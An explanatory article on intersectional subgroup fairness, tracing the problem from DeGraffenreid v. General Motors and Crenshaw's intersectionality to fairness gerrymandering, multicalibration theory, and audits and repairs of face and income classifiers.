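# Intersectional subgroup fairness, fairness gerrymandering and multicalibration

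## Why checking one attribute at a time can miss discrimination

Research on intersectional subgroup fairness studies how predictive models, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, treat groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women or disabled men over 60. A model can give equal results to men and women, and to Black and white people, and still fail one of these combined groups. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have built methods to find and correct such failures across very many overlapping groups. The best known include subgroup fairness, which Kearns, Neel and colleagues presented in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), and multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently at about the same time. The problem is older than machine learning, and lawyers know it from a 1970s employment case.

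### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Five Black women who had lost their jobs at General Motors' assembly plant in St. Louis sued the company and their union under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. They mainly challenged the plant's "last hired, first fired" rule, under which the workers with the least seniority lost their jobs first in a downturn. They argued that GM had shut Black women out for years, which kept them from building up seniority, so the layoff rule continued the effects of the earlier discrimination.

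The Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the figures. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. (Crenshaw, discussed below, says the exclusion ended in 1964.) GM conceded that until May 1970 it kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production, and cited state laws limiting women's hours. Some women worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery, but none was Black. GM then hired 6 Black women as hourly production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees, under 2%, were Black women, in a metropolitan area where they made up nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 GM laid off the workers hired after May 24, 1968, about a quarter of the workforce,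 including every Black woman except the janitor.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the women. The court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, partly because GM had hired women, all of them white, before Title VII took effect. It thought the race claims were viable but wanted to join them to another suit against GM, and it dismissed them when the judge in that suit refused. It would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women as such. The court said the plaintiffs could sue over race or over sex "but not a combination of both", because a combination would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had never intended. The judge also worried that creating new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination",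 would open Pandora's box.

The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning on appeal, but it upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims because of two new Supreme Court opinions.

Thirteen years after the trial ruling, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* to define intersectionality, the thesis that discrimination on several grounds can take forms that cannot be seen by looking at any one ground alone. In her reading, the court had limited sex discrimination to what white women experience and race discrimination to what Black men experience, so a Black woman was protected only where her experience matched one or the other. Crenshaw called this the single-axis framework. She argued that adding the two axes together would not fix it, because the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

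She also noted in a footnote that she knew of no court that had rejected a white man's reverse discrimination claim for combining race and sex. Such a claim relies on both grounds too, because the employer treats neither white women nor Black men worse.

Other appeals courts later accepted combined claims, including the Fifth Circuit in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). But Best and colleagues (*Multiple Disadvantages*, 2011) found in a sample of federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 that plaintiffs who made intersectional claims were only half as likely to win as those who alleged a single ground.

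Machine learning has tended to treat attributes separately, much as the Missouri court did. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith and Boyd (2025) observe that pipelines have traditionally distinguished Black people from white people with little attention to combinations of attributes. They also object that technical work on combinations tends to drop the concern with power and justice in Crenshaw's idea.

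### The basic measures

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A dataset that records sex in two categories and race in four has two protected attributes and eight combinations of sex and race.

Statistical parity holds when every group receives the positive decision at the same rate: a lender that approves 300 of 1,000 men must approve 150 of 500 women. In the notation of Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, this is

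P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

where Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the protected attribute, and a and b are any two of its values.

The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the model labels positive. If 200 defendants would not reoffend and the model flags 40 of them as likely to reoffend, the rate is 20%. Auditors compare this rate between groups because a false positive can seriously harm a person.

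Calibration applies to models that give a score rather than a yes or no. Among people given the score v, a fraction v should have the predicted outcome. For example, about 70 of 100 patients with a score of 0.7 should fall ill.

Popoola and Sheppard restate the well-known result that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model cannot satisfy statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration all at once. Suppose 60% of one group would repay a loan and 30% of another. A lender with perfect foresight makes no errors and its scores are perfectly calibrated, but it approves 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, which violates statistical parity. Someone therefore has to decide which measure fits the harm at stake.

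A fairness check also requires choosing which groups to compare. The usual practice, called single-attribute fairness, is to apply the chosen measure to each protected attribute separately. This can miss discrimination with any measure.

### A model that passes every single-attribute check

Kearns and colleagues show this with a small example. Race and sex are independent, and each has two values that are equally common in the population. The model accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. For 400 applicants, the counts are as follows:

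| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Black people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| White people | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Black men | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| White women | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Black women | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 100 | 0 | 0% |

An auditor who checks sex and then race can find perfect statistical parity on each, even when the violation is as large as it can be in the groups defined by both attributes together.

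Switching to another measure does not help. If half of each combined group truly deserves rejection, the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. Checking calibration can miss a similar problem. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs for every Black man and white woman and for nobody else. The outcome then occurs for half of the men, half of the women and half of each race, so the score looks right when each attribute is checked separately, even though it is 50 percentage points too high for Black women.

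Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit a party.

White men fare as badly as Black women in this example because the population is split evenly. In real populations, group sizes differ, and the smaller group is harmed more. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants: 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women. A model that accepts 200 of the white men, 250 of the white women, all of the Black men and none of the Black women still accepts exactly half of the men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. Yet the acceptance rate is 44% for white men and 0% for Black women. Exact parity on both attributes means that the number accepted falls equally far below half in these two groups, here by 25 people, but 25 people are half of the Black women and only an eighteenth of the white men.

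Fairness gerrymandering can happen without any intent to discriminate. Training searches for a model with low error that meets the developers' constraints. If those constraints require only that average acceptance rates match between men and women, and between Black and white people, then extra acceptances among white women can make up for missing ones among Black women without violating the constraints. Kearns and colleagues describe the gerrymandering as "intentional or inadvertent", and they found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets.

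The General Motors plant was a cruder case than the one in the table. GM had kept nearly all women out of production, so comparing hiring rates by sex would probably have exposed a gap, but the trial court was satisfied because GM had hired some women. *Jefferies* is closer to the table's example. The plaintiff, a Black woman, worked for a Texas non-profit where 60 to 70% of the employees were women and women held 16 of 36 supervisory posts. The job she wanted went to a Black man. By her undisputed testimony, every post she had applied for had gone to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court considered race and sex separately and found no discrimination either way. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the employer had discriminated against her as a Black woman, but it held that fair treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant to such a claim.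 It reasoned that if they count as members of her protected class, discrimination aimed only at Black women has no remedy.

### Why listing every group does not work

One fix is to check the combined groups as well. This is easy with two attributes, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added, as the Missouri judge's remark about permutation and combination implied. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. These counts include only groups that fix every attribute, whereas a group such as "women over 60" leaves the others open. If each of ten attributes can be yes, no or open, there are 59,048 groups, excluding the group that contains everyone.

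Most of the full combinations are nearly empty. A dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per combination on average, and they are not spread evenly. If each of the ten traits occurs in one person in ten, independently of the others, then 848 of the 1,024 combinations have an expected count below one.

Acceptance rates in groups this small are weak evidence of discrimination. Consider a model that accepts people by tossing a fair coin, and so favors nobody. In a group of ten, it will accept three or fewer about 17% of the time. An auditor who inspected 1,024 separate groups of ten would expect about 176 to have an acceptance rate of 30% or lower by chance alone. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work by Zhang and Neill, who tried to audit all possible subgroups, because running so many tests at once risks false discoveries.

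Data on a narrow subgroup can also be too sparse to prove discrimination in court. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case Crenshaw discusses, a Black woman claimed that her employer discriminated by race and sex in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. From 1976 to 1979, Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory positions. The court said that promoting just two Black women would have brought the number up to the expected level, and it declined to find even a preliminary case of discriminatory impact.

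In one respect, an auditor needs less data than this suggests. Kearns and colleagues note that estimating population-wide quantities for all 2ᵈ groups to within a fixed error takes a sample that grows in proportion to d, the number of attributes, and not to the number of groups. But because the error is measured against the whole population, these estimates are too coarse for small groups. If a model rejects all ten members of a group in a population of 10,000, the share of the population that is both in the group and rejected is a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than any ordinary margin of error. Their formal requirement, subgroup fairness, accordingly weights each gap by the size of the subgroup. Computation is still a problem, because checking the groups one by one becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows.

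Even with unlimited data and computing power, it would make no sense to protect every conceivable set of people, because the people a model gets wrong are also a set. If a model is right about 900 people in 1,000, its error rate on the group made up of the other 100 is 100%. Every imperfect model fails such a test, so failing it is uninformative. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in one dataset. Nobody could identify the group in advance either, because its members can only be listed after the model has made its mistakes.

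Individual fairness is at the opposite extreme from fairness for a few broad groups, because it gives guarantees to each person. Some versions require that similar people receive similar treatment. Joseph and colleagues proposed another version, which in yes-or-no decisions amounts to treating each person as a group of one. Such guarantees are attractive, but Kearns and colleagues point out that they seem to require stronger assumptions, for example about how the true outcomes depend on people's characteristics.

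A workable compromise is to choose a group class, which is the collection of subgroups that a method promises to protect, defined by simple rules over the protected attributes. One natural class contains every group that can be described by joining attributes with "and", such as "female and disabled and over 60". Another uses a points system, in which each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed number of points and everyone above a cut-off belongs to the group. A class can contain infinitely many groups and still be manageable statistically, as long as its rules are not too flexible. Theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide up in every possible way. When the VC dimension is limited and the dataset is large enough, a gap that an auditor finds in the data will be close to the gap in the population it came from. The set of misclassified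 people normally falls outside the class, because no simple rule picks it out.

Companies have written such classes of groups into policy without using the mathematics. Kearns and colleagues cite ProPublica's 2017 reporting on Facebook's hate-speech rules, which protected groups defined by race, sex, religious affiliation, national origin, sexual orientation and several other attributes, or by any combination of them. The rules therefore protected Black women as a group in their own right, which the Missouri court had refused to do. Such a class can include only groups defined by attributes that are on its list and recorded in the data. If nobody has recorded disability, no rule can single out disabled Black women, and a model can treat them unfairly while passing every check in the class.

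## What has been proved about protecting many subgroups at once

Choosing a group class leaves open how much unequal treatment to tolerate in each subgroup, and whether any algorithm can find and correct the worst cases in reasonable time. Theorists have studied both questions for yes-or-no decisions and for scores. In both settings, searching for a badly treated subgroup amounts to an ordinary learning problem, which is computationally hard in the worst case, though existing learning methods often handle it fairly well in practice.

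### Subgroup fairness

For yes-or-no decisions, Kearns and colleagues multiply two numbers for each subgroup: its share of the population, and the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A model satisfies subgroup fairness if the product is at most γ, a tolerance that someone has to choose, for every subgroup g in the class:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ.

For the model that accepts only Black men and white women, the product for women as a whole is 1/2 × 0 = 0, because their acceptance rate equals the average. Black women make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below average, so their product is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The model therefore fails for any γ below 1/8.

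For false positives, the share includes only members of the subgroup whose true label is negative, and the gap is the difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. If half of each combined group has a negative label, Black women with negative labels are an eighth of the population. Their false positive rate is 0%, against 50% overall, so the product is 1/16. Black men have the same product because their rate is 50 points above the overall rate.

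Weighting by a group's share of the population avoids the problem of sparse data on small groups, but it protects those groups only weakly. With γ = 0.01, a model is allowed to have an acceptance rate 50 percentage points below average for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

### Why auditing is a learning problem

An auditing algorithm needs each person's protected attributes and the model's decision, plus the true label if the measure is the false positive rate. It does not need the model's other inputs, which a credit-scoring company might keep secret.

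Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a violation is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory. A badly treated subgroup defines a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance. In the example, the model accepts half of all applicants, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time. The rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise accepted" is right 75% of the time, because it is wrong only about white men. Whenever a model accepts half of all people, a subgroup with a product of γ gives a rule that is right with probability 1/2 + 2γ. Conversely, any rule over the protected attributes that beats guessing identifies a subgroup whose acceptance rate differs from the average.

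The general problem is weak agnostic learning. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels, and a class of rules. If some rule in the class has an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must return a rule with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε but must be above zero. It must do this in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The learning is "agnostic" because the definition does not require any rule to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage over guessing is enough. An auditor can give such a learner the protected attributes as inputs and the model's decisions as labels. To audit false positives, the auditor includes only people whose true label is negative. The formal theorem covers models whose overall acceptance rate, or false positive rate, is one half.

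Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every dataset, even if the class contains only groups defined by joining attributes with "and", or only groups defined by a points system. Earlier work had shown that training a model with equal false positive rates can be intractable, and this result shows that even checking a finished model can be.

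However, these results concern the hardest datasets that a theorist can construct. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if logistic regression or another standard method learns well on a particular dataset, it can also audit a model there. If the audit finds a mistreated subgroup, anyone can confirm the finding by counting, but if it finds nothing, the model may be fair or the software may have missed a mistreated subgroup.

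### The Learner and the Auditor

Training a fair model requires many audits, because a correction for one subgroup can harm another. Kearns and colleagues set this up as a game between two algorithms with opposed aims. In its simpler version, each round goes as follows:

1. The Learner trains a classifier to minimise its errors plus the average of the penalties that the Auditor has imposed so far.
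2. The Auditor examines an equal mixture of the Learner's earlier classifiers and looks for the subgroup with the largest product. If the product is above γ, the Auditor names the subgroup and imposes a penalty for it. Otherwise it imposes none.

After the last round, the output is the mixture itself, so a classifier drawn at random from the list decides each case.

A penalty changes how much particular mistakes count. Suppose the Auditor names a subgroup that has too high a false positive rate and contains a quarter of all people with negative labels, and the penalty has a weight of 2. A false positive inside the subgroup then counts as 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5 instead of 1, while one outside it counts as 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The Learner can therefore close the gap by making fewer false positives in the subgroup and more elsewhere. Some solution always exists, because a classifier that gives everyone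 the same answer treats all subgroups equally, though it may be useless.

In the version that provably converges in polynomial time, the Learner adds random noise to the accumulated penalties before it trains each classifier, a technique called Follow the Perturbed Leader. The resulting mixture has an error rate within a chosen tolerance ν of the best that any γ-fair mixture can achieve, and its unfairness exceeds γ by at most a constant multiple of ν. The proof assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves every training and auditing request perfectly, so the result does not contradict the hardness of auditing. By the formula in the proof, the algorithm needs about 6.6 million rounds, each with many training runs, for a dataset of 2,000 people, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

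In their experiments, the researchers used the simpler version, known as Fictitious Play, with linear regression in place of the oracle. This version needs only one request per player per round, but it is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. The stronger theorem therefore does not cover the software they ran, and the case for it depends on how the software performs on data.

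### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Lenders and hospitals often want a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues worried about a lender that learns little about a poor community because it expects little profit there. The lender could score every member at the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but creditworthy members would lose their chance of a loan.

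They proposed two requirements for scores. Write f(x) for the score of person x, p(x) for the true probability of the outcome, and α for the tolerance. Multiaccuracy requires the average score to be right in every group S in the group class:

|E[f(x) − p(x) | x in S]| ≤ α.

Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated in every group, so the condition applies to each score v separately:

|E[p(x) | x in S, f(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

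The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because too few people may receive some scores for those scores to be checked. If the class contains a simple rule that identifies the creditworthy members of the community, both requirements rule out the lender's shortcut.

Multicalibration is the stronger requirement. Suppose two groups, S and T, have 100 people each, and a model scores half of each group 0.3 and the other half 0.7.

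| Group | Score | People | True rate | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 too low |
| S | 0.7 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 too high |
| T | 0.3 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2 too high |
| T | 0.7 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.2 too low |

The outcome occurs for 30% of the 100 people with a score of 0.3 and 70% of those with a score of 0.7, so the model is calibrated overall. The average score in each group is 0.5, which matches the group's true rate, so the model is also multiaccurate. Yet within each group, each score is off by 0.2 from the true rate among the people who receive it. If the outcome is repayment, a lender that approves scores above 0.6 will accept half of S and reject the other half, although both halves are equally likely to repay.

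### Correcting the scores

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that makes any set of scores multicalibrated. It finds a cell whose score is off by more than α, moves the score of everyone in that cell to the true rate, and repeats until no such cell is left. This is a form of post-processing, which corrects a trained model's outputs without retraining it.

In the example, the algorithm might start by moving the 50 people in S who have a score of 0.3 to 0.5. They are a quarter of the population and each was off by 0.2, so the mean squared error falls by 0.2² × 1/4 = 0.01. This move breaks the overall calibration, because the only people left at 0.3 are in T, where their true rate is 0.1. Three more moves restore it, leaving everyone in S with a score of 0.5 and the people in T with 0.1 or 0.9. The mean squared error, measured against what happens to each person, has then fallen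 from 0.21 to 0.17.

When groups overlap, correcting the scores for one can make them less accurate for another, so the algorithm may have to change some people's scores more than once. It still stops, because each correction lowers the mean squared error. If a cell holds a share w of the population, moving its score by a distance δ to its true rate lowers the mean squared error by exactly wδ². It is at most 1 at the start and cannot fall below 0, so an algorithm that corrects only cells with a share of at least w and an error of at least α stops after at most 1/(wα²) corrections.

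In practice the algorithm has to estimate the true rates from a sample, and each correction changes which cells it checks next. Reusing the same sample for every check risks fitting chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced this risk with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much an answer can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Their algorithm submits its current guess for a cell and receives a noisy estimate of the true rate only if the guess is clearly wrong.

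Finding a cell to correct is the slow part. Among people with a given score, membership in a miscalibrated group predicts the residual, the difference between score and outcome. A weak agnostic learner can find such a group without checking every one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that any efficient method for learning multicalibrated scores gives an efficient weak agnostic learner for the same class. Multicalibration is therefore as hard in the worst case as auditing for subgroup fairness, and the same everyday software can help with both.

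The two approaches differ more in their effect on accuracy. The true probabilities are multicalibrated for every possible group class, but they violate statistical parity whenever groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any model, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error against the true probabilities is less than 6α higher. For this guarantee, the algorithm must also calibrate on the sets of people to whom the original model gave similar scores. If the corrections then change the scores substantially, the new scores are more accurate.

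In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) corrected a classifier by repeatedly fitting a simple model to its residuals and using that model to adjust its scores. They proved that if the original classifier made few errors on a subgroup that the auditor can identify, the corrected one cannot do much worse there.

These guarantees assume enough data. Ye and Li (2026) find in *Multicalibration Boosting* that there is a trade-off between calibration and predictive error when they run the audit-and-correct loop on finite samples, and they recommend stopping early to control overfitting. More data does not help if the recorded outcomes are biased, because multicalibration treats them as correct.

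### How much data multicalibration takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) measures a model's error in each group by multiplying the size of each cell's miscalibration by the cell's share of the population, then summing over all scores. The model's error ε is the largest group error. In the example, S and T each have an error of 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Multicalibration with error ε needs about 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for ordinary calibration. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a bound of about 1/ε⁷ on this measure, so halving the error multiplies that bound by about 128.

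A rough calculation explains the third power. To keep rounding errors below ε, a model needs about 1/ε different scores. If n people are spread evenly over these scores, each score has about εn people, and the average outcome among them is uncertain by about 1/√(εn). Getting this uncertainty below ε takes n ≈ 1/ε³. Ordinary calibration avoids this requirement because a model can give everyone the same score, the overall average. Collina and colleagues constructed a fairly small family of groups that rules out such shortcuts and forces the model to learn the fine differences between people.

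With a fixed number of groups k, the number of samples needed stays near 1/ε², because the groups divide the population into at most 2ᵏ non-overlapping pieces and it is enough to estimate the average outcome in each. But the constant factor can be large, since ten groups may produce 1,024 pieces.

Adding groups has a comparatively small effect on the number of samples needed. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, put that number at about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³ for a large enough collection G. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. They also show that fewer samples can be enough for calibrated multiaccuracy, the weaker combination of properties that the original scores for S and T had.

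The first algorithms to reach the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised scores, so the same patient could receive a different risk estimate each time a doctor asked for one. Noarov and Roth (2026) reached the same rate with fixed scores in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*.

These algorithms still go through the groups, or a representative list of them, one at a time. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, replaces the list with an optimisation routine that finds the group that best fits a weighted dataset. The resulting algorithm needs about d/ε³ samples, where d is the VC dimension of the group class. Methods that list the groups need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε², so avoiding the list can require more data.

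The third power also appears when a model must predict cases one at a time and an adversary may choose the outcomes. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T predictions must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This bound matches the best known algorithms and shows that multicalibration is strictly harder than ordinary calibration in this setting.

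A regulator who wants to measure the multicalibration error of somebody else's model may face a harder problem than the developer who trained it. Okoroafor proves that for some group classes where training a multicalibrated model is easy, even approximating this error is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Training is easier because the correction algorithm only has to find one bad cell at a time. Measuring the total error means finding the group whose errors add up to the most across all scores, and the predictions for that group may be too high at some scores and too low at others. With m different scores, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of too high and too low.

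Another natural measure is how far a model's scores would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which no finite sample can establish whether this distance is zero or more than 0.2, because a tiny change in one person's true probability changes the answer. They propose a smoothed version that auditors can estimate from data.

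## What experiments and deployed systems show

Only experiments can show whether the training game works with ordinary software and whether fairness gerrymandering occurs in real data often enough to matter.

### Subgroup fairness on four datasets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, ran Fictitious Play on four public datasets. The first, Communities and Crime, covers 1,994 small U.S. communities, and the model predicts which have a lot of violent crime. The other three are used to predict whether 2,053 law students will pass the bar exam, how 396 school students will do in a course, and whether 2,021 people from the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or more. The researchers defined subgroups using points systems over 3 to 18 protected attributes and measured fairness by the false positive rate.

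The Communities and Crime dataset gave the clearest result. With no fairness constraint, the model had an error rate of 0.12, and the worst subgroup's gap in false positive rates, multiplied by the subgroup's size, was 0.026. Training against the Auditor reduced this weighted gap to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 0.16, a third more mistakes. For a subgroup whose low-crime towns make up 10% of the data, this corresponds to a drop in the unweighted gap from 26 percentage points to under 5. Because the gap is weighted by size, smaller subgroups get less protection.

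The researchers also trained models under single-attribute constraints and then audited them for subgroup unfairness. On three of the four datasets, these models had much more of it than the game's models. On the Student data, single-attribute training never got the product below 0.002 and added over 3 percentage points of error, while the game reached zero and added about 2 points. On the fourth dataset, Law School, single-attribute training did almost as well as the game. Adult has even fewer protected attributes than Law School and still showed a large difference, so having few attributes does not explain the Law School result.

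Some of the difference may be unrelated to combinations of attributes. The single-attribute method could not handle continuous attributes such as age, so the researchers split each one at its mean. The Auditor could split them anywhere, so it could find unfairness along a single attribute that splitting at the mean had hidden.

The game settled within thousands of rounds on the Law School dataset and behaved similarly on Communities and Crime. On Adult, the error rate was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, and loosening the fairness tolerance did not reliably give a more accurate model. Developers can still choose among the many models from such a run, but they lose the predictable trade-off between fairness and accuracy expected from the theory.

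To test whether the Auditor was missing badly treated subgroups, Kearns and colleagues reran the Communities experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and checked 400 subgroups one by one. The product was above 0.02 in 61% of them at the start and below 0.0028 in all of them after 1,301 rounds. The Auditor had therefore not missed anything large in this experiment, but the same check is infeasible with all 18 attributes.

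The researchers measured all these figures on the training data. They did so deliberately, to study how the algorithm behaves, but it remains unclear how well the fairness would carry over to new cases, especially for the dataset of only 396 students. The best result also comes from Communities and Crime, the dataset furthest from individual discrimination. There, a false positive wrongly labels a town as violent, and a subgroup is a set of towns with a certain racial mix, so the experiment cannot show how a model would treat a Black woman who applies for a loan.

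### Auditing and repairing face classifiers

The best-known evidence about individuals comes from an audit of commercial products. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three services that label a face as male or female. Existing face datasets contained few darker-skinned women, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the skin types. In April and May 2017, the error rates were as follows:

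| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three services would have failed a single-attribute check, since each did worse on women than on men and on darker skin than on lighter, so this is not fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense. But the averages hid how concentrated the errors were. Microsoft's error rate for women was 10.7%, which combines 1.7% for lighter-skinned women with 20.8% for darker-skinned women. For Face++, darker skin greatly increased the error rate for women but made no difference for men.

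The African photographs tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs had comparable resolution and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

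For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse, misclassifying 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively. Public criticism probably helped, but mainly at the companies it named. The second audit used the same photographs, so it cannot show how far the improvement extended to other faces.

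Researchers later tested four commercial tools on photographs of Indian election candidates and again found differences between groups, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the U.S. standards agency NIST found in 2019 that false positive rates in face recognition, where a false positive matches two different people, differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. *CIFA* (2026) proposes auditing visual context together with demographic attributes, then repeating the same audit after each repair.

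Kim and colleagues attempted such a repair on their own classifier, a neural network they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. It was 98.4% accurate on similar photographs but far less accurate on the parliamentarians. The researchers used 855 of the parliamentarians to audit and correct the network and kept the other 415 for testing.

The auditor was a simple regression that looked for patterns in the network's errors, using a compressed numerical summary of each image. It did not receive race, skin type or gender as inputs, but it had indirect information about gender because the network predicted gender and its errors depended on the true gender labels. In the first round, the test images that the auditor flagged most strongly showed women, both Black and white. In the second round, they all showed dark-skinned women, so the auditor had identified this intersectional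 group without skin-type labels.

| Group | Original error | After correction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Retraining the last two layers of the network on the same 855 people worked better than the correction, but a customer of a commercial service cannot do that. The correction needs only the model's outputs, and it did better than retraining when the audit set was very small.

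The error rate for darker-skinned men nearly tripled, but this was a rise from one error to three among about 104 men. Errors for darker-skinned women fell from about 35 to 11 among 88, a drop much too large to be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues' "do no harm" theorem applies to groups that the auditor can identify. It limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus 4β, where β is at least the auditor's tolerance divided by the group's share of the population. For darker-skinned men, the limit is 3% plus 4β, so the rise to 2.9% is within it. But the limit is loose. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a group that makes up a quarter of the population, β is at least 0.04 and the limit is at least 19%. The theorem does not cover darker-skinned men if the auditor cannot identify them from the image summaries.

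A larger test suggests that the correction did reduce accuracy for men to some extent. On 6,880 other photographs, mostly of men, it cut the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. The new rate for men is more than four times the old one, so it can satisfy the theorem only because of the 4β term.

Kim and colleagues removed race and sex from the full Adult income dataset, then used data from 3,017 people to correct a model's predictions. Overall error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and it fell in all four combinations of race and sex, though only from 4.8% to 4.5% for Black women. Training a separate model for each combination, which requires knowing each person's race and sex, gave an overall error of 19.7%, probably because it left too few people in each group.

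### When correcting for multicalibration helps

Kim and colleagues started with models that had clear faults. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked how often ordinary models need multicalibration. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, with models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the largest calibration error in any group. They ran multicalibration algorithms, including the original one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, more than 45,000 times.

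On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within the groups too, and correcting them gained little. On three of the five tabular datasets, the worst group's error fell by at most 0.01 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On a dataset of medical spending, the original multicalibration algorithm raised a neural network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104. Theory partly explains the small gains, since under idealised conditions, training a large enough network to minimise its loss already produces multicalibrated scores.

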